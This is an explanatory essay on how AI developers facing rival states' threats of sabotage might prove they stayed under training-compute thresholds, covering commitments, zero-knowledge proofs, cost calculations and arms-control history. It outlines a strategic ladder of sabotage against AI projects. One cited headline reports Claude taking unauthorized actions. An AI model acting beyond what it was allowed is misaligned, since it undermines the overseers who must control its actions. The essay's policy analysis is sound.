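# How AI developers under threat of sabotage could prove compliance, and what the proof would cost them

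## The threat of sabotage and the thresholds developers would have to prove

In arms control, verification means checking a party's claim that it keeps to a limit. Nuclear inspectors count missiles and visit enrichment plants, then compare what they find with what the state declared. Researchers now ask whether similar checks could work for artificial intelligence. The limit would apply to training very capable models, and the evidence of compliance is inside data centers that also hold commercial and military secrets.

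Proving compliance becomes more pressing if states are prepared to attack AI projects that go too far. Suppose a government threatens to sabotage any foreign project above a certain size. A developer (the company or state project under inspection) is compliant if it stays below that threshold, but the rival (the state making the threat) may attack anyway because it does not believe the developer. Reassurance is evidence or conduct that lowers the rival's suspicion. Providing it exposes the developer to losses, called the disclosure cost. An inspector, whether from the rival, an international body or an agreed third party, may leave with trade secrets, the means to copy the model, or a good idea of where an attack would do the most damage.

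### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of the threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

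The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state built it first and kept control of it, that state could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including weapons that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Both outcomes are bad for other states, so they have reason to stop the project before it finishes. They also have the means, because a leading AI project depends on large, visible sites and on companies with weak security. A state that knows this should expect its own bid for dominance to fail, and so hold back.

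The United States and China are the main states involved, though any state able to carry out the threat can make it. States make the threats, but much of the damage would fall on private companies' buildings, staff and software. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, from least to most severe.

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's workplace messages, breaking into staff devices, spying on facilities |
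| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), quietly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupting a data center or its power plant through its computer systems, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or the power plants that feed them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers at once, threatening assets that have nothing to do with AI |

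The lower rungs suit an attacker who wants to deny involvement. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so a developer whose model turns out worse than expected may never learn whether somebody interfered. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment program. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, but they see no practical defense against them. Burying a large data center would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be exposed to insiders and hackers.

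MAIM is modeled on nuclear deterrence, which promises retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that under MAIM states instead act beforehand, whenever they perceive a project as an imminent threat. This matters to developers because a rival's belief can trigger sabotage even if it is mistaken. In the original paper, a state can expect to lose its project if any one rival judges the risk unacceptable.

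Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand transparency from each other, so that they need not rely on spying alone to decide whether an attack is justified. Better information would also protect data centers that only serve consumer AI products. As a precedent, they cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed overflights to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They also propose AI inspectors that would examine a facility's code on site and release only a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant". They argue that a state that wants the benefits of more capable AI has reason to accept verification, because it lowers the risk of sabotage.

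All of this rests on strategic reasoning and Cold War analogy, and several critics doubt that the threat would restrain anyone. Iskander Rehman of the research organization RAND and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat adds little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still steer a determined state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend on defenses. They add that a state that fortifies its sites and refuses every request for transparency gives its rivals ample confirmation of hostile intent, which would mean that refusing inspection has disadvantages too.

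Another worry is how long the arrangement could last. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) analyzed a similar scenario called "Threat of Sabotage". They expect it to stay stable only while states can see well into each other's projects and can reach them to do damage. Both conditions probably held when they wrote, since frontier training needed many thousands of advanced chips, but neither is guaranteed. Security must also be strong enough to keep models away from non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to monitor projects and interfere with them. Barnett and Scher rate the scenario's risk of war as high, and they list the question of what might turn it into an agreement with verification as open for research.

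A developer that maintains proper security for good commercial reasons also cuts off its rival's main source of information, and may look as if it has something to hide. Verification would give the rival information to replace what its spies can no longer see.

### Where the line would lie

A developer can prove that it has kept to a limit only if someone has stated the limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* singles out an "intelligence recursion" as especially dangerous. This is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design the next generation of AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja treat it as a usable red line, but they deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. They point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said exactly how destructive the attack would have to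 be, yet rivals appear unwilling to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja do reject thresholds as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and they expect continuing talks between states to make the red lines more precise.

David Abecassis, another critic, has argued that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it takes months to years. They add that even if the critics are right about speed, transparency would let states commit to earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety.

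A vague threshold for sabotage may well deter developers, but it is nearly useless to one that wants to show it is harmless. An inspector can check how much computation a developer uses or how many chips it has, but not whether it has kept a promise to avoid causing alarm. So for developers to prove compliance, someone has to set a more definite threshold than deterrence requires.

### What the United States and China have agreed

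The published accounts of US–China talks up to early December 2026 contain no such threshold and no means of checking one.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. The summit closed without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The White House then released a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It remained unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed both steps in *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

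Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. Lonergan judges that they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and do not amount to arms control. Such measures can lower the chance of an accidental clash, but they set no limit for a developer to comply with.

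The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and spoke of shared guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim a day later, telling CNBC that both sides want a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government has explained how that would work.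 The rule is about using AI in war, so a developer could train a model of any size without breaking it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Until governments agree on a firmer limit, a developer that wanted to prove its restraint would have to choose its own or borrow one from domestic law.

### Training compute as a threshold

The usual candidate is a limit on training compute, and seeing why takes a little background on how developers make AI models.

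A large language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. In training, the developer feeds the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict the next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode most of what the model can do. The weights are worth stealing because anyone who copies them, and has the software and chips to run them, can use the model without paying to train it.

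Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with fractional parts. The best-known legal threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission. Unless it successfully argues that its model is an exception, it also has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft.

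The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a convenient example because it is set in law and the arithmetic is the same at any threshold. No government has proposed bombing developers who reach it. A threshold for sabotage would presumably be much higher, since outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above 10^25 FLOP.

For most language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

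training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 more. (Some models use only part of their weights on any given token, and for those the formula counts only the part in use.)

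Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63% of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The developer could train the same model on about 23.8 trillion tokens in total before reaching the threshold.

An inspector could also estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and speed. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 in large training runs, would need about 4.4 million hours for the example above. Ten thousand such chips would need about 18 days. Compute is appealing as a threshold largely because it can be tied to physical equipment in this way, although better training methods each year let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute.

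Both routes rely on information that developers guard. Many companies keep the size of their models and the amount of training text secret, and competitors can learn from logs of chip use how efficiently a company trains. The records behind a statement such as "we used less than 10^25 FLOP" could therefore reveal much more than the statement itself.

### Commitments, attestations and zero-knowledge proofs

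Cryptographers and chip designers have tools that might let a developer support such a statement without handing everything over.

A commitment is a short digital fingerprint of some data, which the developer publishes while keeping the data private. Changing a single character of the data would change the fingerprint, so the developer cannot swap in a different version later without being detected. A developer could commit to its training records on the day a run ends and show them to an inspector months afterwards.

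An attestation is a statement about what software a chip ran, or how its owner used it, signed with a secret key inside the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with the secret key and that nobody has altered the statement since. Chips in a data center could attest to their part in a declared run, which is a training run that the developer has reported and opened to checking.

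A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you could prove to a color-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, differ in color. The friend holds the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same color, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the friend can be confident that the colors differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

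A developer would apply the same principle to a much larger statement, such as that the training run recorded in a published commitment took fewer than 10^25 operations. The proof would cover only that run. Undeclared compute, meaning chips and training runs that the developer has never reported, would need some other kind of check.

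## Why a compliant developer might invite inspection

Most forms of inspection cost money and reveal information about the developer, so a developer that has stayed below the threshold needs to know what it would gain in return. That depends on how much its rival can find out without inspection, and on what the rival does when it is unsure whether the developer has complied.

### How much a rival can see

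Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot watch each other's AI projects well enough for MAIM to work. Intelligence agencies are most likely to track chips, computing power and data centers, but these are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Arnold shares Abecassis's worry about sudden breakthroughs, and adds that at least a dozen American laboratories, some spread over several sites, are a lot to watch. It is also hard to tell whether a state is spying on a project to judge it or to copy it.

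Poor visibility leads to both false alarms and missed violations. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, conclude that it was pulling ahead, and trigger sabotage. Or they might miss a new model design and let China reach superintelligence first. A compliant developer has to worry about false alarms, which become more likely the more its rival fears missing a real violation.

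Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They say the transparency they propose would reduce this danger. This is a fair defense of MAIM against the alternatives, but in making it they concede that rivals have poor visibility into each other's work.

Evidence from inside a company suggests that the critics have a point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Such acceleration is close to the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and colleagues propose as a red line. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at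 both organizations remained very uncertain. Foreign spies, with less access, would presumably find the acceleration even harder to judge.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls it circular to demand inspections under threat of sabotage, because a state cannot enforce a red line that it cannot monitor, and it cannot monitor this one without the inspections. The state could instead threaten things unconnected with dangerous AI, but that would amount to blackmail. MIRI prefers earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on chip manufacturing or on how much computing power a state gathers in data centers. A developer that volunteers evidence also avoids the circularity, since nobody has to force it to provide any.

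### When inspection pays

A small calculation can put a price on reassurance. Suppose the rival believes with probability q that the developer has crossed the threshold. If the rival lets such a project continue, it loses L. Sabotage costs it K, which includes the risk of retaliation, and for now assume that sabotage always works. The rival strikes if its expected loss from waiting is greater than the cost of striking:

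qL > K

Suppose, for illustration, that q = 0.3, L = 10 and K = 2. The rival's expected loss is 3 if it waits and 2 if it strikes, so it strikes, even though it thinks the developer is probably compliant. It would hold back only if q were below K/L, which is 0.2 here.

Now suppose the developer agrees to a test that misses 20% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant developers. Imagine 1,000 developers in the same position, 300 of which have crossed the threshold. The test passes 60 of these violators and 665 of the 700 compliant developers, so 8.3% of the developers that pass are violators. It flags the other 240 violators and 35 compliant developers, so 87% of the flagged developers are violators.

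| Result | Share of developers | Rival's belief (q) | Expected loss from waiting | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 0.30 | 3.0 | Strike |
| Pass | 72.5% | 0.083 | 0.83 | Hold back |
| Flag | 27.5% | 0.87 | 8.7 | Strike |

Let D be the developer's loss from a strike and C the disclosure cost. Without the test, a compliant developer loses D for certain. With it, the developer pays C and still suffers a strike 5% of the time. Inviting the inspector pays if

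C + 0.05D < D, which means C < 0.95D

A compliant developer that would lose $10 billion in a strike should therefore accept a disclosure cost of up to $9.5 billion. The rival also benefits, because its average loss falls from 2 to 1.15. Of that, 0.6 comes from violators that the test misses and 0.55 from striking the developers that it flags.

The limit is this high only because the strike was otherwise certain. More generally, a developer should pay at most D multiplied by the reduction in its chance of being attacked. If q starts at 0.15, the rival won't strike without a test, but a false flag would raise q to 0.74 and prompt a strike, so the developer should refuse even a free test. If q starts at 0.6, a pass lowers it only to 0.24, and the rival still strikes. With these numbers, the test helps only when q starts between 0.2 and about 0.54.

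A violator could also gain from inspection, because it passes the test one time in five. If it would lose D in a strike, it would accept disclosure losses of up to 0.2D to take the test. An offer to take a test with losses below that level is therefore weak evidence of compliance. An offer to take a test with higher losses is better evidence, because a violator would lose by making it, at least as long as the rival strikes every developer that the test flags.

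MIRI doubts that sabotage would work as well as the calculation assumes. Developers monitor training closely and can restore a saved copy of the model, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a strike removed only half of the rival's expected loss, the rival would save 1.5 at a cost of 2, so it would not attack even without inspection. The less a rival can achieve by sabotage, the less a developer should give up to prevent it. The calculation also keeps K fixed, although an inspector who learned where to strike would lower it.

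### What silence reveals

The rival may also draw conclusions from a refusal to be inspected. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. They showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers will assume the worst about any seller who stays silent, so nearly every seller will disclose it, a result economists call unraveling.

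Suppose five developers have used 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of training compute. The rival knows the list but not which developer used which amount, and each developer wants the rival to think that it used little. If all stay silent, the rival assumes the average, 6, for each of them. The developers that used 2 and 4 can lower the rival's estimate of their use by proving their totals. The average of the other three is 8, so the developer that used 6 now wants to prove its total as well. The average of the last two is 9, so the developer that used 8 does the same. The rival can then infer that the one developer still silent used 10.

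A rival could treat silence as guilt if proof were free, but Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this inference fails when disclosure is costly, for example because it helps competitors. In the example, suppose proof costs 2.5 and each unit of suspected compute costs a developer 1. The developer at 2 would gain 4 by proving its total, so it does. The average of the rest is then 7, so the developer at 4 would gain 3 and also proves its total. The average is now 8, and the developer at 6 would gain only 2, less than the cost of proof, so it stays silent and the rival overestimates its compute.

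Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A limit on training compute would concern this same kind of information. Instead of publishing everything, Anthropic gives METR access similar to an employee's, but it kept the right to redact what METR published. In the November assessment, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing. A rival that took the redactions as a sign of guilt would be ignoring an obvious commercial reason for them.

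Silence can also mean that the developer has no evidence to show. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that company managers sometimes have no information to release, and that investors cannot tell these managers from ones who are hiding bad news. An AI developer might not have kept records that an inspector would accept, especially for a training run that ended before anyone asked for them.

If proof is free and conclusive for those of the 1,000 developers with good records, only violators and compliant developers without such records will stay silent. If half of the 700 compliant developers lack good records, the silent group consists of 350 compliant developers and 300 violators, and the rival's estimate of the chance that a silent developer is violating rises from 30% to 46%. If only a tenth lack them, it rises to 81%. Silence looks worse as more compliant developers keep good records. The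 rival would strike a silent developer in both cases, and by then a compliant developer could not create the missing evidence. Developers therefore have reason to publish commitments to their records during a run, before they know whether anyone will want to see them.

### Reasons to keep quiet

A state may want others to overestimate its arsenal. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspection. Doubt about whether it has them can deter its enemies without the expense of building them, so ambiguity can even reduce proliferation. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is the usual example. By 2003 it no longer had stockpiles of such weapons, but it had avoided making that fully clear, partly to keep Iran uncertain, and this did not prevent the United States from invading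 that year.

This reasoning applies poorly to AI projects under threat of sabotage. Uncertainty about weapons deters an attacker because the weapons, if they exist, could be used to retaliate. An unfinished AI model is of little use for retaliation, and a developer that makes it look more advanced than it is only raises q. Ambiguity might still suit an armed force that already uses capable AI. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* accepts that militaries may choose to look threatening to deter attacks. Some may also find that convincing proof of good intentions would restrict them too much.

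A developer in the lead may be more concerned about keeping its flexibility. Regular proofs would be hard to stop, because the rival would notice and suspect that the developer had exceeded the compute threshold. A developer that wants the option of exceeding the threshold later therefore has a reason not to start. Proof of its training compute would also show competitors how much they need to match.

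The company and its government may also disagree about whether inspection is worth it. Suppose a strike would cost a company $10 billion and the rest of the country another $30 billion. A test that removes 95% of the risk is worth $9.5 billion to the company and $38 billion to the country as a whole. If inspection would cost $15 billion in lost trade secrets, the company will refuse, although the country would have a net gain of $23 billion.

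A government could close this gap by compensating the company or making inspection compulsory. Brundage favors rules that require companies to share certain information, so that none takes a commercial risk by sharing it alone. Companies could also gain, because it is easier to be careful when competitors can show that they are careful too. Such rules would not protect a company from foreign competitors outside the scheme. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), point out that companies have joined restrictive arrangements before, some to charge higher prices or keep access to lucrative markets, and some to get state help with the costs of compliance.

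Vaynman and Volpe are nevertheless pessimistic about inspecting AI itself. International inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's armed forces, but inspectors of an AI project might see algorithms and data that matter throughout the economy and the military. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the harm to security from such openness will always outweigh the benefits. In the terms of the calculation above, C would be too high for everyone. Their conclusion assumes that inspectors need to see the algorithms and training data, so it is weaker for a threshold that inspectors could check from the amount of compute alone.

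### Reassurance and reward

In another chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND describes three ways for a state to avert attacks on its AI projects. It can make an attack less likely to succeed ("protect and preempt"), promise retaliation ("threaten and respond"), or make leaving the project alone more attractive to the rival ("reassure and reward"). Reassurance lowers q in the strike calculation, and rewards lower L by giving the rival a share of the benefits. With q at 0.3 and K at 2, a deal that cut L from 10 to 6 would reduce the rival's expected loss from waiting to 1.8, which is below K, so the rival would hold back without any inspection.

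Mueller lists measures including joint AI development by American and Chinese firms and transparency about AI projects. A state could even deliberately leave its own AI infrastructure open to attack. Mueller thinks reassurance may work better with other countries than between the United States and China, at least in the near term. Reputations change slowly, and foreign observers can nearly always find something that fits their suspicions. Promised rewards also need to be credible, so they work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

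A state cannot make its data centers as safe as possible while leaving them exposed to reassure a rival. Openness can reduce hostility, but it can also make an attack easier. Mueller adds that China's leaders may have no interest in attacking American AI projects and might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them. In that case, American developers would have more to fear from espionage than from sabotage, and less reason to invite inspection.

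Proof also won't protect a developer if the rival will attack regardless. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1966 that threatening to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person expects to be safe by stopping. Reid Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls the difficulty of guaranteeing that safety the assurance dilemma. A state that moves forces into position and takes a hard public line makes its threat more believable, but it also makes the target less likely to believe that compliance will be enough.

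If r is the probability that the rival strikes a developer that has passed the test, the most a compliant developer should pay falls to 0.95(1 − r)D. If r is one half, the developer with $10 billion at stake should pay at most $4.75 billion. If the rival is certain to strike, the developer should pay nothing.

Vague thresholds make the dilemma worse. Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity partly by comparing it to law, where words such as "reasonable" restrain people without a precise definition. But a defendant can argue in court about what was reasonable, while a developer would have no such hearing before a rival struck. Mueller warns that an exact red line lets an opponent go right up to it safely, which is a drawback for the state making the threat but is the safety a compliant developer needs.

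### The bombing of Osirak

Accepting nuclear inspection did not protect Iraq from attack. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had found no violation. The UN Security Council condemned the attack and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system.

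Israel did not trust the inspections to detect misuse of the reactor, and it regarded a nuclear-armed Iraq as a threat to its existence. It argued that it had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. In terms of the strike calculation, Israel thought that the test missed too many violators, that L was enormous and that K was about to rise.

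The result depends heavily on the size of L. If L is 100 instead of 10, a pass on the test described earlier leaves an expected loss of 8.3, about four times the cost of striking. The rival would hold back only if its suspicion fell below 2%. Reducing suspicion from 30% to that level, with the same rate of false flags, would require a test that misses no more than about 4.5% of violators. Superintelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, would make L at least 100 for a rival. A test that reassures a mildly worried government could therefore fail to reassure a frightened one.

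Israel also worried about what Iraq would do later. IAEA inspectors could report what Iraq had done with its nuclear material so far, but Iraq might have expelled them once the reactor was running. Similarly, an AI developer that proves its last training run was small still has the chips to start a bigger one, and may have undeclared compute as well. Israel had also never agreed to accept the inspectors' findings. A developer could ask for such an agreement before admitting inspectors, but would have no way to enforce it.

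*Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources to argue that Israel's bombing triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route. A rival that sabotages a compliant developer similarly risks driving it to hide its next project better and turn inspectors away. If the rival takes this into account, K is higher than the cost of the attack alone suggests, and the developer needs less evidence to be safe.

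### Anthropic's delayed training run

Announcing restraint burdens a developer much less than inspection does. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage of his announcement. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

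No rival government had demanded the delay, and it did not involve a threshold, but it is still a useful example of how much an unverified declaration can prove. Evidence changes a rival's belief only if a compliant developer is more likely to produce it than a violator is. A company that was secretly continuing its training run could have published the same words. If the rival thinks both kinds of company would do so, q stays at 0.3 and the rival strikes as before.

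A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had perhaps just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake delay, and that by lying Anthropic would sacrifice its reputation for very little gain. Both replies have some merit. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work, and many of them would probably notice if the delay were fake. Anthropic had also been listed on the stock market since November 19, so misleading investors could have legal consequences.

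Even a genuine delay is weak evidence if the developer loses little by it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If it is roughly right, a company racing as fast as it could might also accept a six-week delay. Lifland would prefer a pause in AI research and development, partly to "signal seriousness to China".

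Chinese officials could also find reasons for suspicion in the announcement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Better security for the weights would make Anthropic harder to spy on, too. If Mueller is right about how foreign audiences form their views, these points would matter more to Beijing than a six-week delay.

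Anthropic itself wants more than announcements of slowdowns. When it disclosed an earlier slowdown, it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, much as some banks have resident supervisors. He called this the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable.

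METR might be able to use its current access to check whether a training run really started in January. But METR is an American organization that works inside Anthropic with the company's permission, and Anthropic can redact what METR publishes. The Chinese government would have little reason to rely on METR, and would more likely ask to send inspectors it had chosen or helped to choose.

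## How inspection can help an attacker

Inspectors chosen by a rival would learn whether the developer has stayed below the threshold, but they would also see where the power lines enter the data center, which buildings hold the chips and how long staff take to repair a fault. This knowledge would lower the cost of sabotage, K, which the strike calculation has so far kept fixed at 2.

When a developer passes the test described earlier, the rival still expects to lose 0.83 by waiting. It holds back if K, its loss from striking, is 2. If the inspection lowers K to 0.7, the rival expects to lose less by striking than by waiting, so it attacks a developer that it considers 92% likely to be compliant. The developer then suffers the strike after paying for the inspection.

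A smaller drop in K can do harm later. If K falls to 1, the rival still holds back after the developer passes an inspection, but from then on it would strike whenever its suspicion rose above 10%, instead of 20%. Passing covers only the period up to the inspection, while the layout of a data center may stay the same for years.

### Transparency against security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman treat this problem as the main obstacle to arms control in general. They argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for arms races, does not fully explain them, because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked. They built a mathematical model to explain why states so rarely allow this.

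The model has a monitoring state (here, the rival) and an arming state (the developer and its government). They bargain over something that both want, such as territory, in many short rounds:

1. The monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as a strike or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a settlement.
2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
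3. If it accepts, it decides whether to spend an amount k on secret arming, which succeeds with probability λ.
4. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the arming state is open.

Openness can also weaken the arming state in a conflict, because the monitoring state may use what it has learned to fight better. Without a deal, the arming state arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that it stays closed to avoid weakening itself in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which the other side expects anyway.

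A deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it. Leaving out the small discount for a one-round delay, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is what the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict, the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. If λ = 0.1, S = 5, G = 40 and k = 1, the monitoring state must detect at least 56% of failed attempts. If G rises to 50, it must detect at least 78%.

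With these numbers, no monitoring would be good enough once G passed 60. Coe and Vaynman avoid that case by assuming that rounds are short, so an attempt rarely succeeds before the other side can react. An AI project that went from harmless to decisive within days would violate this assumption.

Under the security requirement, monitoring must not improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring is high enough to meet the first requirement and low enough to meet this one.

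The strike example can show both outcomes. Suppose inspections at three depths each wrongly flag 5% of compliant developers but miss different shares of violators. The last two columns give K after the inspection, first for a site with few other secrets and then for a site with many.

| Inspection | Violators missed | Expected loss after a pass | Few other secrets | Many other secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
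| Light | 60% | 2.13 | K = 1.9, strike | K = 1.8, strike |
| Medium | 20% | 0.83 | K = 1.6, hold back | K = 0.7, strike |
| Deep | 5% | 0.22 | K = 1.2, hold back | K = 0.2, strike |

At the first site, a medium or deep inspection protects a compliant developer. At the second, no kind of inspection does, because the rival would still expect to lose more by not striking than by striking.

Coe and Vaynman's model is more pessimistic than this example in one way. In it, the monitoring state may attack even when it is certain the other side has complied, because winning would bring it a better settlement. A rival that wanted to weaken its competitor's economy anyway might likewise sabotage a data center it knew was compliant.

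### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors checked whether Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programs also protected him. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

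American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996. Coe and Vaynman rely on work by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the more familiar explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to be unsure whether he had weapons. They conclude that if full inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted them and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war is hard to establish, since the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam throughout the period.

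Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian aircraft to bombers. France insisted on inspections, but Britain resisted them because they would have revealed how far its military stocks had run down, which the head of its navy department called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and it feared that France would stop believing the promise if it learned of the shortages.

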